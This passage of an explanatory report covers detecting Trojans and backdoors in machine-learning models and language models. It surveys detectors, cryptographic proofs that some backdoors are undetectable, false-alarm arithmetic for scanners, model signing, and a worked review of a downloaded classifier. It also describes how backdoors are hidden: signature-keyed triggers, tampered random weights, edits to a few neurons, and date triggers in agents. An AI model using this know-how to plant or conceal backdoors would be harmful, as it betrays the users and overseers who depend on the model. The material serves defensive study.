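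CLIBE, a detector that Rui Zeng and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, takes another approach to triggers without fixed wording. Designed mainly for text classifiers, it searches for a small change to the weights that makes the model give a few ordinary texts the suspected label, then tests whether the same change works on other texts. The change tends to carry over more easily in a Trojaned model, so CLIBE doesn't try to reconstruct the trigger. The team scanned 49 popular models from Hugging Face and found one that probably contained a Trojan. PICCOLO has also done well on triggers without fixed wording, with an AUC of about 0.9 on two attacks that used them against text classifiers.

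Large language models are harder to check for Trojans because they can produce so many different outputs. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover a trigger's meaning when they already knew what the Trojan did. They looked for changes to the model's internal activity that would produce the hidden behaviour, then compared these changes with features they could interpret. This worked on toy Trojans but failed in more realistic settings. A reviewer would normally know neither the trigger nor the hidden behaviour.

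### What would a reviewer need?

All these tools need the model's weights, so a company that only sends questions to a model on a supplier's servers would have to ask the supplier to run the scan.

| Tool | Clean data | Reference models | Computing time | Likely obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight statistics or selected weights | None | Usually 100 or more, with labels | From about ten minutes for a round of small models to 34 hours for round 13 | Finding or training similar models |
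| Last-layer test | None | Optional, but useful for setting the limit | Very little | The Trojan has to affect every class |
| Trigger inversion | Some correctly labelled examples | None for the basic method; many for some versions | Minutes to days for each model | Time, and triggers of an unexpected kind |
| Microsoft's scanner | None; a few general prompts are enough | None | Hundreds of generated texts, then tests of the candidates | It checks for only two kinds of behaviour |

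Clean data is usually the easiest to get. A buyer of a traffic-sign classifier can photograph some signs, and CLIBE needs only a small set of ordinary texts. Reference models are harder to get because they must resemble the suspect model, and the reviewer must know which ones contain Trojans. NIST has published its TrojAI training sets, which help if the suspect model shares one of their designs. Otherwise, the reviewer would have to train dozens or hundreds of models, which for large language models would be far too expensive for most companies.

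Training a detector on more reference models can make it more accurate. One TrojAI detector for image classifiers, which combined trigger inversion with a trained classifier, became about 10% more accurate each time the number of reference models increased tenfold. A company that checks hundreds of similar models could spread the cost of the reference models across all of them, but a company with one unusual model could not.

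For smaller classifiers, a reviewer could start with weight analysis if suitable reference models exist, then run trigger inversion on the models it flags. One of the TrojAI teams suggested this combination because weight analysis is fast and trigger inversion can produce a trigger that the reviewer can test. Weight analysis can miss Trojans, though, so the reviewer should also run trigger inversion on any model whose failure would cause serious harm, whatever its weight analysis score. For a language model with downloadable weights, Microsoft's method is more practical because it needs no reference models. Microsoft's paper gives the settings and prompts, so a team with the right skills could rebuild the scanner and add tests for the behaviour that worries it most.

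## What does a clean scan prove, and what should a review add?

If a model passes a weight-level detector, its buyer knows that one kind of search found nothing. Better detectors could reduce the remaining doubt, but cryptographers have proved that no practical detector can remove it for certain models.

### Can a Trojan be undetectable in principle?

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays another company to train a loan classifier. The model is accurate, but the company keeps a secret key that lets it change any application very slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves it. This works like a neural Trojan with a different trigger for each input, and only someone with the key can work out the trigger.

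The researchers define undetectability by comparison with an honest trainer. No practical program should be able to tell the two trainers' models apart, where "practical" means that its running time doesn't explode as the models get larger. Any such program then satisfies

true positive rate − false positive rate ≤ ε

with ε too small to matter. A source code scanner also has equal rates, but only because it doesn't read the weights. The detectors in this definition may be much better informed.

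The first result applies to any classifier, but it assumes the detector can only send the model inputs and read its answers. The proof also assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. The altered model checks each input for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and misbehaves only when it finds a valid one. Without the key, nobody can find an input on which the altered model and the original disagree, so more testing would not help the bank.

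Opening the model file would help because, according to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), the checker is explicit and easy to discover in the weights. This result is therefore mainly a warning to customers who use a model over the internet and never receive its file.

The second result is more troubling for reviewers, because the detector also gets the weights, the computation graph and the training data. The result covers two kinds of network, each with one layer of intermediate units. In both, the first table of weights contains random numbers, and training changes only the second table. The dishonest trainer runs the agreed program on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. For one kind of network, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are too hard to solve. Newer encryption methods rely on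 the same assumption. For the other, the proof assumes that no practical program can find a certain faint pattern in random data. If these assumptions hold, no practical detector, existing or future, would do better than guessing on these networks.

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that under standard cryptographic assumptions "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible". This claim is broader than their theorems. For example, their second result does not cover the digit classifier, which has one layer of intermediate units, because training changes both of its tables of weights. The researchers call that result a proof of concept because training changes the initial random weights in most networks. They leave open whether such a backdoor could survive that training.

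*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) points out two more obstacles. Nobody has a formula for the weights of an ordinary trained network, so a proof has no exact description of a "clean" one. Networks with several layers are also harder to analyse, because each layer changes what the previous one passes on. Relatedly, *Interactive Simulations of Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bajcsy and Bros, 2024) notes that a backdoor might flip the output of the first layer without changing the network's final answer.

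Researchers are working on these gaps. Choudhary and colleagues propose a version for image classifiers that are already trained. Kalavasis and colleagues' method covers arbitrary networks and language models, but it depends on a way of scrambling programs that is still impractical.

### A stronger proof for a narrower class of networks

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, a paper from July, allow the detector unlimited computing power. Their result covers networks with many layers, but only if they meet three conditions:

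1. the first layer multiplies the input by a fixed table of random numbers and produces a shorter list;
2. the later layers roughly preserve distances, so they neither magnify small differences nor erase large ones;
3. the inputs are whole numbers within a limited range, such as the brightness of pixels.

The digit classifier meets only the third condition. Training changes its first layer, and its last layer reduces 300 numbers to 10, which erases differences.

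With the backdoor's key, an attacker can turn any input into a very different one that the model treats as almost the same, but cannot choose the model's answer. This might be useful against a system that compares faces, for example, but it would not make a model classify every digit as a 7.

| Result | What the detector sees | Models covered | Assumption | What the key allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
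| Goldwasser and colleagues, first result | Answers only | Any classifier | One-way functions exist | Changing the answer for any input |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, second result | Weights, graph and training data | Two kinds of network with one intermediate layer and random first-layer weights | Lattice problems, or finding a faint pattern, are hard | Changing the answer for any input |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | All the weights | Networks that meet the three conditions | None for hiding the backdoor; hard lattice problems for its advantage | Making a very different input look almost the same |

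Bogdanov and colleagues need the lattice assumption only to show that nobody without the key can find such pairs of inputs. The 2022 paper did not prove an equivalent result for its own backdoors. Bogdanov and colleagues report that, in the lattice-based version of those backdoors, someone without the key can find even stronger manipulations than the key provides.

"Statistically undetectable" allows ε to be greater than zero. If the first layer reduces *n* numbers to *m*, ε is roughly √(*m*/*n*), leaving out constants and logarithms. The researchers demonstrated their method on a model for pictures of clothing with *n* = 784 and *m* = 256, which gives about 0.57. A gap that wide would allow a detector with a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 3%. The theorem therefore does not show that this model is undetectable, and the researchers leave exact figures for particular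 sizes to later work. The rough formula gives 0.01 only when the input is 10,000 times as long as the first layer's output.

Honestly trained networks of this kind also contain similar pairs of inputs, but nobody knows what they are. A reviewer would want to find out whether the trainer knows such a pair, though the weights contain almost no evidence of that.

Attackers who can only poison the training data have fewer ways to hide a Trojan. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers Trojans that enter a model only through the labels of its training examples. The attack fails unless the model can use these examples to learn which inputs are triggers. If it can, a defender with the same number of examples can learn this too, by running the same training procedure. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The attacker's success and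 the defender's rose together when the trigger rule was learnable, and both stayed at chance when it was hard to learn.

But this defender already has examples of inputs that do and don't set off the Trojan, which Kaneko says come from simulated attacks or from investigations after an incident. A reviewer with a newly downloaded model usually has no such examples. The proof is also only about reconstructing the trigger rule, so it does not guarantee that anyone will notice the Trojan in the first place.

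### How much does one scan change the odds?

Undetectable Trojans are so far mostly a theoretical problem. A more immediate problem is that Trojans are rare, so even a good detector's alarms can be mostly false. The same could be true of the scanners for agent skills.

Suppose a site hosts 1,000,000 models, 100 of them Trojaned, and scans them with a detector that has a 90% true positive rate and a 1% false positive rate. These figures are invented, since nobody knows how common neural Trojans are.

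| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trojaned | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| All models | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms are right, or about 0.9%. In general, if a share *p* of the models are Trojaned,

share of alarms that are right = *p* × TPR / (*p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Here *p* is 0.0001, and the false alarms outnumber the correct ones by 111 to 1.

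The detector also misses 10 Trojaned models. A model that passes has about a 1 in 99,000 chance of being Trojaned, compared with 1 in 10,000 before the scan. This roughly tenfold reduction is useful, but the chance is low mostly because Trojans were already rare.

A clean result is weaker evidence when the model comes from a riskier source. If 100 of a supplier's 1,000 models are Trojaned, the same detector flags 90 of them and 9 clean models, so 91% of its alarms are correct. But 10 of the 901 models that pass are Trojaned, or about 1 in 90.

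A second detector could help narrow down the 10,089 alarms on the big site. If it had the same rates and its mistakes were unrelated to the first detector's, it would flag 81 of the 90 Trojaned models and about 100 of the 9,999 clean ones. About 45% of the remaining alarms would then be right, but missed Trojans would rise from 10 to 19. Assuming unrelated mistakes is optimistic, because one natural Trojan could set off both detectors.

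A tester would need to scan about 300 clean models without a false alarm to be 95% confident that a scanner's false positive rate is below 1%. Microsoft's test included only 13 clean models.

Microsoft has since recommended using advanced AI agents to audit weights, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026). In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood, Exabeam's head of information security, calls the idea promising but objects that Microsoft gave no detection rates, false positive rates or costs. Without those two rates, a buyer can't do the calculation above.

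### Does a signature make a model safe?

A dishonest vendor could use a genuine key to sign a network that opens a door for a spy. The signature would prove who supplied the network, but it wouldn't show whether the network contains a Trojan.

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a signature format from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). The supplier's program calculates a fingerprint of every file, lists the fingerprints and signs the list with a private key. The buyer's program checks the signature with the matching public key, recalculates the fingerprints and compares them with the list. One list can cover the weights, settings and datasets, so a change to any of these files makes the check fail.

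The buyer still has to know whose signature to expect, because the format accepts keys and certificates that suppliers create themselves. An impostor can therefore produce a valid signature with their own key.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), distinguishes several claims that a supplier can sign. An integrity claim ties the supplier's name to particular files. A provenance claim describes how the supplier made the model and from what. Other claims can cover properties of the model, such as its score on a test. Nobody can alter a signed claim unnoticed, but the supplier may have been mistaken or lying. CoSAI states that signing alone does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness.

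If a supplier signs a model's weights only on publication, the signature will cover any changes an insider made after training. CoSAI therefore recommends signing as early as possible. Buyers should check the signature after downloading the model and ideally again just before loading it.

Signatures can make Trojans easier to detect by helping a reviewer obtain a trustworthy original for comparison. Microsoft researchers showed that changing fewer than ten of a model's neurons can create a Trojan. One of them, Dimitris Papailiopoulos, told Help Net Security that AI agents can spot such changes, but that reliable detection requires a comparison with the unmodified weights. Ordinary fine-tuning changes weights broadly, whereas these Trojans make large changes in a few places. Microsoft recommends comparing every version of a model with its declared base model before deployment and after each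 update. This comparison can't reveal a Trojan that was already in the base model.

OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that the model-sharing sites NVIDIA NGC and Google's Kaggle had integrated the signing format by July 2025.

### Bills of materials and official guidance

A software bill of materials lists a product's components. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026), the US cybersecurity agency CISA noted in 2023 that these lists should cover AI models and their dependencies, including data. CISA and its G7 partners have since published minimum elements for AI systems. *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), a June summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, notes that the guidance is voluntary.

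Free tools and manuals also exist. OWASP, a software security foundation, announced in *Evolving AI Transparency* (2025) that it was now hosting a program that generates bills of materials for AI. It published the first edition of its *Authoritative Guide to AI ML BOM* in March 2026.

If somebody discovers a Trojan in a popular model, a company with accurate component lists can quickly find out which of its products contain that model. The lists don't help anyone discover the Trojan, and they depend on suppliers to report their components honestly.

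NIST's 2024 guidance identifies the parts of a model that are critical for security and recommends ways to protect them. NIST is also adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI. *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (January 2026) outlines what the first documents will contain. NIST has since renamed the project "Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems" and says it will cover model weights, training data and test data.

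There does not appear to be an official pass-or-fail test of models for neural Trojans. NIST's TrojAI collection is probably the closest, but it tests detectors, and a company would still have to decide what result is good enough for its own model.

### A review of one downloaded model

Suppose a bank wants to read the amounts on handwritten cheques with a digit classifier it found online. The download includes the weights in both pickle and safetensors formats, a description of the graph, a Python script that loads the model, and a signature. The bank should first check that the model is safe to load, because several of the later checks run it.

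The bank first checks the model's origin. It confirms that the signature belongs to the expected supplier, records the exact version and asks for a bill of materials. If the supplier adapted the model from another one, the bank also gets the original for comparison. A valid signature shows that the signed files haven't changed since the supplier signed them. The supplier may still be dishonest, or may have unknowingly trained the model on poisoned data.

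Next, the bank keeps the safetensors file and deletes the pickle, so that no program can load the pickle by mistake. This rules out instructions that run when the weights load, but not a Trojan in the weights or malicious code in the other files.

The bank then runs a model file scanner on everything in the download that it can read. A pass rules out the dangerous functions and patterns the scanner recognises, but the download may still contain newer attacks.

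The loading script gets an ordinary code review. Bandit or Semgrep can check how it loads files, and a person can read the whole script and ask why it needs each library. These checks should catch well-known mistakes and any openly suspicious command, but they could easily miss a package several dependencies away that replaces one of PyTorch's functions.

The graph is simple to inspect in this case. It should contain two multiplications, each followed by φ, and the supplier should be able to explain anything else. If the bank has a trustworthy copy of the design, comparing the graph with it rules out added branches, but not a Trojan in the weights.

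A network this small is also unusually easy to test with weight-level detectors. Trigger inversion needs only ten searches, and the bank could train its own reference models for weight analysis. Clean results make a small, fixed trigger less likely, but other kinds may remain. If a search finds a suspicious pattern, the bank can add it to its own cheques and reject the model if the pattern reliably changes the answers.

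The bank does the trial run on an isolated computer. It tests the compiled version it plans to use, because compilers can add or activate Trojans. It runs the model on several thousand of its own cheques, measures the accuracy for each digit separately, and records which files the program opens and whether it tries to use the network. This can rule out poor accuracy on the bank's cheques and reveal any harmful behaviour the test sets off, but it will miss a Trojan whose trigger never comes up. ITPro gives the example of an AI agent whose trigger is a date in 2027. A tester who thought to move the computer's clock forward could catch that one.

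Once the model is in use, the bank can protect itself without detecting a Trojan. A cheque gives the amount in figures and in words, so a second system can read the words and send any mismatch to a clerk. If the bank checks only large amounts to save money, small cheques remain exposed. For AI agents, Microsoft recommends limiting permissions and outgoing network traffic, running the agent's code in isolation, and requiring a person to approve important actions.

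Goldwasser and colleagues analyse another such protection, in which the bank could run the model on several copies of each image with a little random noise added and average the results. A small secret change to the image then loses its effect if the noise is larger than the change. Too much noise makes the model inaccurate, and an attacker who knows how much the bank uses can plan for it. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that some backdoors survive a little extra training, so that is not a dependable alternative.

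Monitoring can't rule out a Trojan, but it can limit the damage and preserve evidence. If the bank keeps the images of misread cheques, investigators may later have the examples that Kaneko's method needs. When the supplier releases a new version, the bank has to repeat the checks, starting with the signature.

### Which tools cover which parts?

The table covers all the parts of a model, including the training data and training code, which the bank in the example never received.

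| Part | Source code scanner | Model file scanner | Graph inspection | Weight-level detector | Signature check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | No | No | No | Only through its effect on the weights | Later changes, if the supplier signed the data |
| Training code | Known mistakes, but probably not a sabotaged loss | No | No | Only through its effect on the weights | Later changes, if the supplier signed the code |
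| Libraries | Known mistakes, if the source is available | No | No | No | Later changes, if the publisher signed them |
| Instructions in the saved file | No | Yes, with errors | No | No | Later changes |
| Computation graph | Very few rules, and only for graphs written as code | Some products | Yes, with a trusted design | Not reliably | Later changes |
| Weights | No | No | No | Yes, with errors | Later changes |
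| Loading program | Known mistakes | No | No | No | Later changes, if the supplier signed it |

A trial run has no column because it tests the file, the graph, the weights, the libraries and the loading program together. If something goes wrong, the reviewer has to work out which part caused it.

A source code scanner could check the training code, but few suppliers include that code with a finished model. Buyers can ask for a signed provenance claim about the training, or pay for an audit at the supplier's premises. The audit would have to cover the random numbers used in training, or it would miss the tampering in Goldwasser and colleagues' second result.
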